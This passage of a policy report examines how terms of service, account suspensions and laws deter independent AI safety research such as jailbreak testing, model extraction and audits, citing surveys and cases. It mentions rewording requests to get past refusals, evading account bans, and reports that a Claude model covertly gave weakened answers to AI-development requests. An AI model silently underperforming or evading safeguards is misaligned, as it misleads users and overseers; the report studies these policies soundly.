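Longpre and colleagues think that the risk of suspension may deter many researchers even where a lawsuit is very unlikely, because they need the same accounts for other work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory has five projects that depend on one company's models, and that each would lose $30,000 worth of work if access ended. A jailbreak study with a 10 percent chance of causing a suspension then has an expected cost of $15,000, even with no chance of a lawsuit. The laboratory bears that cost itself, so a supervisor may reject the study before any lawyer reviews it.

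Replacing a suspended account can be difficult. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that suspended researchers could lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and that companies blocked their credit cards and email addresses. Opening another account under a false name risks claims of hacking and fraud. Switching to a competitor's model may not save the team's other projects if they need new results comparable with those from the first company's model.

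### The seven developers compared in 2024

In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the published policies of seven developers. To get full marks for legal protection, a company had to promise a safe harbor for research on model flaws in general, not just security flaws. The comparison also covered whether a company explained in detail how it enforced its usage policy, told users why it blocked a request, and let them appeal penalties.

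| Developer and system | Legal protection | Explained enforcement | Gave reasons | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Partial: security and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | None | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | Partial: security only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Pi | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Partial: some security and privacy research | No | No | No |
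| Midjourney, version 6 | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | Partial: stress testing, with conditions | No | No | No |

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the comparison, concludes that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI came closest, after widening its promise in response to a draft of the paper. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed deliberate attacks on its API if researchers immediately reported any output that broke its rules and used that output only to document the attack.

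The protection that Meta and Anthropic offered was weaker than it looked, because both companies reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A researcher could follow every published condition and still lose the protection if the company disagreed about their motives, and would learn this only after doing the work. That gives university counsel little reason to lower their estimate of *p*, the probability of a legal threat. The promises also covered mainly traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone else's account. Meta's extended to extracting training data from Llama 2, but neither company's covered getting a model to produce hate speech.

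Midjourney, which makes an image generator, went further in discouraging research on copyright. Its terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money". To check whether the generator reproduces film stills, a researcher has to make it produce images that the warning covers.

Longpre and colleagues support safe harbors, which might have made them grade strictly, but anyone could check most of their ratings against the companies' published policies. The table's age is a larger limitation, because every system in it has since been replaced and several of the policies have changed.

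### Current rules on jailbreak testing

The next table summarizes the rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude. For OpenAI, it draws on the consumer terms, the Services Agreement, and *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, 2026. For Anthropic, it draws on the consumer terms and the usage policy. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an automated summary of that policy, gives November 12, 2026 as the date the current version took effect.

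| Activity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak testing | Forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Forbids bypassing "protective measures" |
| Reverse engineering | Forbids it, and counts model extraction as a form of it in the Services Agreement | Forbids it |
| Automated queries | Forbids automated extraction from ChatGPT, but offers an API | Requires an API key |
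| Training other models on outputs | Forbids it for models meant to replace OpenAI's | Requires prior authorization |
| Publishing results | Applies a separate sharing and publication policy | Forbids conduct that risks "reputational harms" |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) already contained the ban on unsolicited safety testing. OpenAI does not define the phrase, which might refer to using ChatGPT to test other people's systems, although the ban on circumventing safeguards would still cover most jailbreaks of OpenAI's own models. The policy also allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", subject to its rules on training other models. If a team sends a model 500 harmful requests from a published benchmark, without disguising them, and counts the refusals, the team could call this benchmarking, while the company could call it unsolicited safety testing. The team's argument is much weaker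 if it rewords the requests to get past the refusals.

Researchers can avoid the problem if the company has invited the test. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that pays outsiders who report certain kinds of misuse and safety problems. It covers prompt injection that takes over another person's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. The program excludes general jailbreaks, but OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, which researchers can apply to join. OpenAI may also reward other findings that show a direct path to harm and a specific fix. An academic studying how often a chatbot gives bad advice about self-harm might not have a specific fix to suggest.

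The bounty also covers ways of evading account suspensions, so a researcher who reports one to OpenAI may earn a reward. But a student who evades a ban to finish an image study has breached the contract and taken on serious legal risk.

OpenAI welcomes research by hackers acting in good faith in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* (2025), which refers them to its bug bounty page for detailed rules but contains no promise not to sue. University lawyers who want that promise in writing have to look for it in the bounty rules, then check whether it covers a study outside the bounty program.

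Anthropic's rules against hacking make an exception for people who use Claude for security research on systems they own, with the owner's permission, or within an authorized bug bounty or disclosure program. For example, someone may use Claude to look for flaws in their own server. To look for flaws in Claude itself, a researcher would presumably need permission from Anthropic, which owns it, or a place in one of the company's programs.

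In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney prohibited much of the published work on jailbreaks. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* suggests that such terms are still common. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through one account, and it requires customers to get approval before any red teaming because most of those companies' terms do not support it. Customers who go ahead without approval risk losing access to a developer's models, so buying through an intermediary does not avoid the developer's rules.

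### Extraction, automated queries and publication

OpenAI's consumer terms and its *Europe Terms of Use* both forbid attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its models, except where the law does not allow such a ban. The Services Agreement also specifically forbids "model extraction or stealing attacks", with no exception for research. A team that queries a model to recover part of its architecture therefore breaches the agreement, even though the access rule in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably does not cover such queries after *Van Buren*.

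The rules on automated queries also affect ordinary studies. A team that wants to send 10,000 prompts cannot use a script to collect answers from ChatGPT, but it can pay to send the prompts through the API. Anthropic likewise allows automated access through API keys but not through its consumer service. A company's consumer product may have different instructions and filters from the model behind its API, so an API study may not show what the public sees. The team can either type prompts into the product by hand, which limits it to a smaller sample, or test the API and explain the difference in its paper.

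OpenAI's consumer terms give users ownership of the outputs, which helps researchers who want to quote them. Its Services Agreement, however, has a "No Publicity" clause that forbids each side to put the other's name on its "websites, media, or marketing materials" without written permission. Read literally, this could stop a laboratory with a business account from naming OpenAI in a study on its own website. The heading suggests that OpenAI meant the clause for advertising, and a court would be unlikely to apply it to a scientific paper, but a cautious lawyer might still raise it.

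Anthropic's clause on reputation could cause more difficulty. Its consumer terms forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to harm of any type, including "reputational harms", and a study that finds serious flaws in Claude might well do so. The researcher could reply that the terms govern how people use the service, not what they later write about it. Anthropic would also need a reasonable basis for its belief, so the clause gives it less freedom than the "sole discretion" in its 2024 research policy.

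### The rules against distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers object to it mainly because of competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three large campaigns and argues that distillation helps foreign laboratories get around American export controls. OpenAI also objects on safety grounds, because a model trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models may gain their capabilities without their safeguards.

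OpenAI's November 2026 policy forbids using its models or outputs to prepare training material for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The ban covers labels, scores and rankings as well as text, and applies even if someone else trains the resulting model. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) calls this a clarification of existing restrictions and says that express permissions in existing agreements continue.

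How far this restriction reaches academic work depends on the study. Extracting a model's training data is not distillation, because it doesn't involve training another model, although the rules on extracting data may still forbid it. A team that trains a small imitation of a commercial model to measure how easily others could copy that model has more difficulty defending its work. It can argue that it built the imitation as evidence rather than as a substitute, but that argument weakens if it releases the imitation for others to use. The Services Agreement also forbids the extraction attack, whatever the team's purpose.

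Safety researchers also train classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. The May 2025 agreement expressly allows customers to use OpenAI's outputs for this, as long as they do not distribute or sell the classifier. Academics normally want to release their classifiers so that others can check the results. They could still do so if the classifier does not compete with OpenAI, but OpenAI offers moderation tools, so a classifier for harmful text might count as competing. Anthropic's terms are no clearer about what counts as competition. Its commercial terms ban work on a "competing product or service" without defining the phrase, according to ConductAtlas. An archived version of its consumer terms banned competing products "including to develop or train" any AI model, which could cover a student's classifier or only a commercial competitor's chatbot.

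Sharing data raises a similar problem. OpenAI's policy also applies when someone later supplies outputs from an evaluation for training it forbids. A team that posts its transcripts so that others can check its work has not supplied them for that purpose, but it can't control who downloads them. Some teams may share only scores, which would make their findings harder to reproduce.

OpenAI separately forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning" (reasoning the model does not show the user) by circumventing safeguards. This material could be useful to safety researchers because it may reveal why a model gave a harmful answer. Researchers can report leaks of proprietary information about reasoning through the Safety Bug Bounty, but this does not give them permission to collect enough hidden reasoning for a study.

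xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also bars consumers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and its enterprise terms extend to products that are merely "similar" to its own.

### The limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic began enforcing its rule against developing competing models by limiting its own model, Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card, a document describing the model and its safeguards. Anthropic wrote there that it had made the model less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. Using Claude to develop competing models already violated its terms, Anthropic explained, and it added the technical limit to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

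Researchers were angry that Anthropic did not tell users when the limit applied. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 openly passed restricted requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model, but gave deliberately weakened answers of its own to requests about developing AI models. Critics argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it will not. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but people who train models for research would be far more likely to make the affected requests than people who want help with an email.

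A hidden limit can also spoil an experiment. Suppose a university team measures how well Fable 5 can help build another AI model, to judge how soon AI might speed up its own development. If the safeguard weakens the answers without notice, the team will report that the model is less capable than it is. Researchers whose account is suspended at least know that something has happened and can appeal.

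Within days, Anthropic told *WIRED* that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguards visible, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic kept the limits themselves, which Willison would have preferred it to drop. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*, reported that experts still expected the limits to hinder Chinese AI laboratories. They could also affect an academic team that trains its own small model to study how dangerous behavior develops, because some of its requests would look much like a competitor's. But the team would now know when that happened, and could use another model for that part of the work or mention the problem in its paper.

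### Licenses for downloadable models

Longpre and colleagues found that much of the red teaming they knew of in 2024 used Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could run them on their own computers without risking an account. But these models still come with a license. Meta could withdraw permission to use Llama 2 if it decided that a researcher had not acted in good faith, and a user also lost permission by relying on the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit. A team that lost its license would still have the model on its computers and could finish its experiments, but this would go against the developer's stated wishes, and university counsel might well tell the team to stop.

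Some licenses impose far fewer limits. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and expressly allowed users to train other models on R1's outputs. Researchers could therefore use R1 for a distillation study that OpenAI's terms might forbid, though the results would not show how well OpenAI protects its own models.

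### Whether companies enforce the terms, and whether researchers read them

Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's enforcement of its terms was often lax, although they knew that it and three other companies had suspended accounts during public-interest research. OpenAI may tolerate jailbreak papers because it finds them useful, does not notice the tests, or wants to avoid looking bad by suspending academics. Researchers cannot safely rely on that tolerance, since under OpenAI's terms its failure to enforce a rule "is not a waiver" of its right to do so later.

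If researchers follow earlier teams' example, as Longpre and colleagues observed, many may know what others have done without being penalized but little about the terms they themselves agreed to. A lawyer who reads the contract finds a ban on safety testing, while a student who reads the research literature finds dozens of published jailbreaks of commercial models, so they are likely to disagree about the risk of the same study.

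## What researchers say legal risk does to their work

In Park and Thomas's 2026 interviews in the United States and the United Kingdom, researchers describing the legal risks they had faced mentioned contracts more often than hacking laws. The study is the fullest account so far of how legal risk affects research, but it covers computer science, particularly computer security and online platforms. AI safety researchers have given much less testimony, and the main source is a paper whose authors were campaigning for better protection. The case that legal caution holds back AI safety research therefore depends partly on how similar that research is to the work Park and Thomas studied.

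### Interviews about three decades of research

Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers and eight supporting professionals for a total of 54 hours between November 2024 and January 2026, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security researchers. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents going back more than thirty years, so some took place under laws that courts or officials have since narrowed.

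Park asked participants for good experiences as well as bad ones and promised them anonymity. The call appeared on disclose.io's own forum, where the group offered to help find people. Readers of that forum probably know and worry more about legal risk than most researchers do. The eight professionals broaden the study because together they have supported thousands of researchers, but people seldom contact a defense lawyer unless something has gone wrong.

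Pisaniello and colleagues, who include Park and Thomas, warn against treating the results as statistics. The analysis is qualitative, the cases are too varied to compare numerically, and the trends rest largely on participants' impressions. They rank contract law first because participants brought it up most often. The ranking does not show what share of researchers have had trouble over a contract, or how likely a new project is to run into such trouble.

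To protect participants, the study also leaves out much of the context around each quotation and doesn't show which quotations come from the same person, so several striking remarks could come from one researcher. It gives only the researcher's account of each dispute, not the company's or the university's.

### The laws that researchers worry about

Participants named contract law most often as a legal risk, followed by the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. They said essential research often may breach terms of service, some of which restrict what researchers can report as well as what they can test.

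Researchers who publish a critical finding about a company risk a defamation claim, in which the company says the finding is false and has damaged its reputation. The usual precautions about access do not help, because the company objects to the conclusion rather than the method. An AI laboratory could face such a claim if it reported that a named chatbot encourages self-harm.

An earlier study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, done before the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren*, gave more prominence to hacking and copyright law. Help Net Security reported that the 20 security researchers in that study were unsure what counted as exceeding authorized access, and how much legal weight a company's terms carried in deciding it. The two studies recruited people differently, and many of Park and Thomas's cases may predate the legal reforms, so the contrast is only weak evidence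 that those reforms moved researchers' worries from hacking law to contracts. Some of Park and Thomas's participants also doubted that the improvements would last, because many depend on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance.

### Abandoned projects and hidden flaws

Some of Park and Thomas's participants had dropped or withheld work. One had given up a conference talk: "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Another said the risk was driving them away from their research area.

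Some researchers who find a security flaw tell neither the company nor the public, because they fear the legal consequences of reporting it. Pisaniello and colleagues call this "stockpiling." The flaw stays unfixed, and the researcher's collection of flaws becomes a target for theft, bribery or coercion. Three of the study's participants had been offered "life-changing money" for their collections and their silence, in some cases by people they could not identify. One said they had seriously considered an offer that could have paid to move their whole family to a better neighborhood, but had not sold.

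Participants said that legal threats were costly and disruptive even when their legal basis was doubtful and the company never followed through. One participant, threatened over research done in graduate school, was too frightened to eat and lost weight. A few faced far worse consequences, including prison time on convictions that courts later overturned. People with experiences like these are more likely to be interviewed about legal risk than people with routine ones, so these cases don't show how severe the consequences usually are.

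Other participants carried on with their research, which many saw as a public service. Some felt a duty to report even flaws they had found by accident. They took precautions such as using public data, collecting as little as possible, reading the terms carefully or avoiding contracts. Some published anonymously or reported flaws through an intermediary. Anonymity is harder for academics, who need published work under their own names to get jobs and promotion.

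It is often hard to tell whether researchers take a precaution because of the law. Those in the Center for Democracy & Technology's study set rules for themselves, such as identifying themselves to the owners of networks they scanned and gathering little or no data from the computers they reached. These habits reduce legal risk and protect other people, and participants gave both reasons. Counting every such precaution as harm done by the law would exaggerate the chilling effect. The study also found that some researchers misunderstood the barriers they faced. An accurate explanation of the law might have helped them more than a change to it.

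### How often a threat changes the work

Two surveys measured how common legal threats are, and both concern security research. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, surveyed more than 100 people who look for flaws in other companies' products. Almost a quarter had experienced legal threats or action over their research. In Doe and Whittaker's pilot survey, open from December 2025 to January 2026, 52 percent of security researchers had experienced them.

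Doe and Whittaker's survey probably attracted people who had received a threat, so the difference is not good evidence that threats have doubled. Its 112 respondents were 22 journalists and 90 researchers, most of whom were employees.

Of the respondents who had received a legal threat, 63 percent did not retract or change their work. Yet 44 percent of all respondents, including some who had never received a threat, said that fear of threats had affected their research or reporting. The second question also covered threats from criminals, so the two figures are not directly comparable. They do suggest that fear can change a project before there is anything to retract, an effect that a count of withdrawn papers would miss.

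The 63 percent figure also fits poorly with Penney's theory that a threat aimed at a particular person has an especially strong chilling effect, because most respondents who received such a threat stood by their work. Penney could reply that the survey asked about work already done, and that a frightened researcher may choose a safer subject next time. One respondent who had received legal demands and a subpoena still submits work, but no longer under their own name.

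The survey also bears on how a university should estimate the cost of a threat. Among respondents who said that they or their employers had faced legal threats, 79 percent reported an informal one, such as an email or a call, and 69 percent a formal letter or demand. Only 8 percent reported a lawsuit. Suppose, with invented costs, that answering a letter costs a university $20,000 and fighting a lawsuit costs $1 million. If 8 percent of threats lead to a lawsuit, the expected cost of a threat is

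0.92 × $20,000 + 0.08 × $1,000,000 = $98,400.

A university lawyer who assumes that every threat ends in court would overestimate the cost about tenfold. The share of threats that reach court may be lower than 8 percent, because many respondents had received several threats. But the survey is too small and self-selected to give a reliable figure.

The researcher does not always make the final decision about publication. Some respondents retracted because an employer did not want to fight a lawsuit, and others because they had no employer or lawyer to support them. One security researcher delayed publication because their company "didn't want to deal with legal intimidation".

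### Asking the company for permission

A cautious university lawyer may suggest that researchers ask a company for permission before testing its product. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues studied how well this works. Four well-known security researchers, two academic and two independent, asked 75 makers of consumer electronics and software for permission to test a product, such as a printer, smart toy, drone or home device. Only some of the requests mentioned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, to see whether mentioning the law made companies more defensive.

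Some companies gave consent, with or without conditions on when the researcher could publish. Most were unwilling to give up their right to take legal action, and either would not discuss permission or attached significant restrictions to it. The study counted 30 of the 75 companies as responsive. A researcher who asks may therefore never get an answer, and one who is refused is worse off than before, because they can less easily claim that the company had no objection.

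The study's recruitment provides some of the best evidence of caution. Three of the seven people who first agreed to take part, two academics and one independent researcher, later withdrew. Two of the three feared retribution from companies that they or their staff often dealt with, and some of their projects received company funding. They also had little to gain from the study, and a refusal could have prevented them from testing a product later. These withdrawals are decisions people made at the time, while most interview evidence relies on what people remember or think they would have done. Their fear was about relationships and money as well as lawsuits, so a legal safe harbor would not remove it.

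### University counsel and personal lawyers

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues expected academics to have an advantage over independent researchers, partly because universities have their own lawyers. They did find a significant difference in how responsive companies were to the two groups. But Park and Thomas's participants had mixed feelings about university lawyers, and their experiences with them were more negative than positive.

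Some researchers had received strong support from their universities, which had protected them against cease-and-desist letters or defended them in court. Others said that university counsel had worked against their interests. One participant said of such lawyers, "They are not there to protect the researcher." Most researchers regarded lawyers in general as an important resource, but some avoided them because they expected delay or a simple no.

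Universities sometimes state the conflict openly. The University of Waterloo, in Canada, states in its procedures that its general counsel's office advises the university as an institution. Canada's federal research funding agencies hold that researchers need legal advice independent of the institution. Waterloo researchers can ask the university to pay for such advice and can file a grievance if it refuses. The procedure concerns participant confidentiality, so a researcher facing a legal threat over a jailbreak study could not count on it. However, a university could extend the arrangement to cover legal threats.

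Researchers who hired their own lawyers reported overwhelmingly positive experiences, according to *Above the Parapets*. The lawyers reviewed drafts and dealt with companies for them. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that merely appearing for a client often made a company drop its threat. If so, researchers can get much of the benefit of a lawyer early, at little cost compared with a trial.

The contrast between the two kinds of lawyer is partly due to timing. Researchers usually meet university counsel when they need an approval that counsel can refuse, and hire a personal lawyer when they already face a threat that the lawyer can try to end, so they are likely to feel more grateful to the personal lawyer. Those who can afford one may also have stronger cases or more senior positions than those who can't. But the two lawyers also represent different clients. University counsel represents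 the university, which can settle a dispute by abandoning a paper, while a personal lawyer has to consider that the researcher may want to keep it.

A sociologist's essay, Contexts' *doing qualitative research as if counsel is hiding in the closet*, describes a case outside computing in which a failed legal threat changed a researcher's later work. The author faced the threat before publishing a book and had to spend thousands of dollars on a lawyer, although Columbia University's ethics committee had approved the research. After hours of calls, lawyers for the university and the publisher agreed that the author had done nothing wrong, and the book could go ahead. The author now works as if a corporate lawyer were watching every step.

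Park and Thomas's participants advised telling the university about risky work early, so that it would be more likely to help if the researchers faced a legal threat. That advice is hard to follow at a university whose lawyers tend to reject such work. Early notice may end the project, but without it, administrators may first hear of the study from a company's lawyers.

Participants who had worked in both universities and industry generally said they felt better protected in industry. These are impressions and don't compare what happened to similar projects, and some employers in Doe and Whittaker's survey withdrew work to avoid a dispute. Other evidence about industry researchers covers their access to models as well as their legal protection.

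### What AI researchers have reported

The most direct testimony about AI safety work comes from informal discussions summarized by Longpre and colleagues, who did not report how many people took part or how many shared each view. The main worry was losing an account. Park and Thomas's ranking of laws could not capture this worry, because a company needs no legal claim to close an account.

Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive to test milder attacks but do not say how many studies it changed. They attribute this incentive to the reactions of other researchers as well as companies. A student who decides against generating violent pictures of politicians may worry more about how a conference audience will react than about a letter from a lawyer.

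Researchers also disagreed about basic rules, such as whether to warn a company before publication, what kinds of red teaming were acceptable and whether to publish the prompts that worked. In computer security, a researcher usually reports a flaw privately and waits for an agreed period, often 90 days, before publishing. AI research has no similar custom, which helps explain why some researchers shared findings only privately, making their work harder to reproduce. Legal protection alone would not settle what researchers should publish.

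Researchers also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of joining its access programs, and those without connections might never get a reply. A researcher who relies on such a connection has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, much like the academics who withdrew from the permission study in 2017.

The popularity of Meta's downloadable Llama models is limited evidence of legal fear, because much of the other red teaming that Longpre and colleagues knew of used OpenAI's models. Many researchers were nervous about testing OpenAI's models, but the models were capable, widely used and available through an API, and OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules. If legal fear had been the main influence, fewer researchers would presumably have chosen a company whose terms prohibited the work. Little of this research used the image generator from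 Midjourney, which suspended accounts more than any other company Longpre and colleagues knew of. Suspensions may have deterred researchers, but Midjourney also had no public API, so large-scale tests would have been difficult anyway.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was skewed because it consisted of people who had chosen to do safety research, and left out those who chose not to, lacked access or were deterred by legal uncertainty. That bias would tend to understate how much legal risk deters research, while their wish to persuade companies would tend to overstate it.

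Interviews with people who audit AI systems support part of this account. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) found that auditors who collected data from outside a company had to guard carefully against legal liability and retaliation. Even internal auditors could face some personal legal risk. One interviewee said liability was a main reason to hire an outside contractor for an audit instead of an employee. The study covers auditors in general, so it is better evidence about data audits and product evaluations than about jailbreaks.

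*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that AI developers have targeted researchers over their work, and that some researchers were told to remove parts of their findings. A paper with missing results can look complete to readers, so this interference is even harder to detect than a change of topic.

Similar problems occur outside universities. NetGain Partnership's *Sustainably Managing Risks and Threats to Independent Research on Technology and Society* drew on interviews with 14 researchers at civil society organizations, news outlets and similar groups, and found that restrictions on data had blocked some research and discouraged other work. These researchers had no university lawyers to reject their projects, which suggests that universities are not the only cause of the caution academics describe.

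### Surveys of AI safety researchers since 2025

No published survey since 2025 appears to have asked AI safety academics directly whether legal risk had made them change or drop a study. In the closest study, *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They recruited survey respondents mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which attracts both technical safety researchers and people who study ethics and policy. About 71 percent of the respondents worked in academia.

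Bo and colleagues ran a survey to find out why AI safety researchers so seldom study human participants. They asked respondents how much a lack of resources or knowledge, or problems with the methods, had held them back. Respondents' main barriers were time, funding and access to participants, and many also described tensions with mentors or institutions. The survey did not cover the legal risks of testing commercial models.

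These findings still matter to the argument about legal caution because they show how many other reasons researchers can have for not doing a study. If a laboratory lacks the money for an experiment, removing the legal risk will not be enough. A survey that asked the same people to rate fear of suspension or legal action alongside time and funding would show which matters most. It would miss people who had left the field, but it would reach many who have never thought of themselves as having a legal problem.

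*Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in AI red teaming in China or closely connected with it, including five university researchers. The questions covered their daily work, their testing strategies and how they assessed risk, but not whether they feared the law. The study therefore leaves open how legal risk affects their work.

### From security research to AI safety

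Without such a survey, the case for a serious chilling effect in AI safety depends on comparison with security and platform research. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* draws a close comparison because AI companies' terms prohibit or discourage the search for flaws, much as software companies' terms have for decades. AI safety and security researchers also publish under their own names, which makes them easier to find than people who attack systems for profit. At most universities, a jailbreak study and a security study would go to the same lawyers, who represent the university in both cases.

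AI researchers depend more on accounts than security researchers do. Someone studying a home security camera can buy one, take it apart, and keep it even if the manufacturer objects. Park and Thomas's participants could sometimes avoid agreeing to a contract. A researcher who wants to test a commercial chatbot normally has to accept the terms first, and can lose access halfway through. In this respect, the experience of security researchers probably understates the problem for AI safety.

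Some of Park and Thomas's participants had dealt with police or gone to prison, but since *Van Buren*, an academic who tests a chatbot through an ordinary paid account has much less to fear from hacking law. A university lawyer who relied on the worst cases in the security interviews would overestimate the criminal risk of most jailbreak studies. Those cases are more relevant to tests of AI agents that might enter someone else's computer, or to researchers who return under a false name after an account suspension.

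AI researchers also have an alternative that security researchers often lack. If a company's terms make it risky to test its chatbot, a team can study a similar attack on a downloadable model. By contrast, testing one brand of medical device doesn't show whether another brand is safe. Legal caution may therefore lead AI safety researchers to redirect more studies and abandon fewer. The number of papers could stay the same while researchers learn less about the products most people use.

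Security researchers have had much longer than AI researchers to establish their position. They now have customs for reporting flaws, a federal charging policy and an exemption from part of copyright law, though many problems remain. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* argues that early conflicts in computer security eventually led to these reporting customs. If AI is developing in the same way, the older incidents in Park and Thomas's study may reflect AI researchers' present position better than the recent ones do. But AI companies can copy arrangements that took security researchers decades to win, so AI researchers may get them sooner.

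The comparison is stronger for some kinds of AI research than for others. The table gives the closest match for each kind and what it suggests.

| AI research | Closest match in security or platform research | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Testing a product's defenses against its terms | Fear of contract claims, but much less of prosecution |
| Model extraction | Reverse engineering software | Fear of contract claims and some of hacking law |
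| Evaluations of deployed systems | Testing a platform with invented user profiles | Fear of fraud claims if the accounts are false, and of defamation claims over the results |
| Data audits | Collecting data from online platforms | Most of the same fears, including political pressure |

The comparison is closest for data audits, because some of them are platform research. Park and Thomas's participants thought legal risk was growing in this area, where powerful people had objected to findings they disliked and threats had become more political. One researcher described how pressure from politicians led a university to close entire research programs and lay off staff. An AI laboratory that audited a platform's data for political bias could face the same kind of pressure, and would depend on its university's administrators to resist it.

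## Cases from jailbreak, extraction and product testing

Few disputes over AI testing are public in enough detail to show who objected, why, and what happened to the work. In the best-known ones, the company acted against an artist, a newspaper or someone at a technology organization rather than an academic. Academics appear mainly in the extraction studies, which do not describe any punishment.

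### Film images from Midjourney

Around the end of 2023, the artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted pictures. Southen got recognizable images from many films with almost no effort, and nothing in the output showed that they came from existing works. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who helped with the investigation, wrote in a newsletter that Midjourney retaliated the same day. According to Longpre and colleagues, the company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or justification.

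Midjourney gave no reason for objecting, so its motive can only be inferred. It threatens to pursue users who knowingly infringe copyright, and Longpre and colleagues read this clause as a penalty for such research, though it does not mention research. Still, a company that film studios might sue has an obvious reason to dislike tests that could produce evidence against it.

Southen carried on, and in January 2024 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published the results as Marcus and Southen's *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which also covered OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. Marcus reported that a journalist at Tom's Hardware soon reproduced the main finding. Southen lost money and time to the suspensions, but the findings still reached the public.

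A university laboratory might not have continued. Southen had no supervisor or university counsel to satisfy, and probably no other experiments that depended on the account. Longpre and colleagues' description also suggests that continuing meant opening new accounts, the step that would most worry a lawyer concerned about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Longpre and colleagues also know of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell what the researchers were testing, which rule the company applied, or whether they got their accounts back. Some of the researchers were probably academics, because most of Longpre's co-authors are. The Midjourney case is better known partly because Southen was willing to be named, and later became a co-author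 of the paper.

### The New York Times and the word "hack"

*The New York Times* tested whether ChatGPT would reproduce its articles, and attached more than 100 pages of examples to its copyright complaint against OpenAI. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case. *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024) quotes the motion, in which OpenAI said the newspaper had "paid someone to hack" its products. OpenAI claimed that the tester had made tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, and used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use.

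The newspaper replied in March that it had needed only the opening words or sentences of its articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). Goldman's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* quotes the newspaper's lead counsel as saying that what OpenAI called hacking was "simply using OpenAI's products to look for evidence" of copying.

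OpenAI's motion gave four grounds for dismissal: that some of the alleged copying was too old to sue over, that the newspaper had not shown OpenAI knew of specific infringements by users, that its claim about removed copyright information was defective, and that copyright law displaced its unfair-competition claim. None of these depended on how the newspaper had tested ChatGPT. The hacking allegation served to make the newspaper's evidence look contrived, and Longpre and colleagues overstate its legal role when they describe the motion as an attempt to have the lawsuit dismissed on that ground.

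In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the newspaper proceed with its claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by users. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reports that the judge relied on the examples and on allegations that infringement by users was widely publicized. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) explains that OpenAI won dismissal of the newspaper's claims about copyright information. OpenAI had not asked for dismissal on the ground of hacking, so the judge did not have to decide whether the tests were hacking.

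The case is only a partial guide for academics. The newspaper tested ChatGPT in order to sue, and had lawyers ready to answer the accusation of hacking. An academic who studies copied text usually doesn't plan to sue, but plaintiffs can use published results, so a company might attack the academic's methods too. A doctoral student accused of hacking in a court filing would find it harder to reply than the newspaper did, even if the company never sued the student.

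### Hidden reasoning in 2024 and 2026

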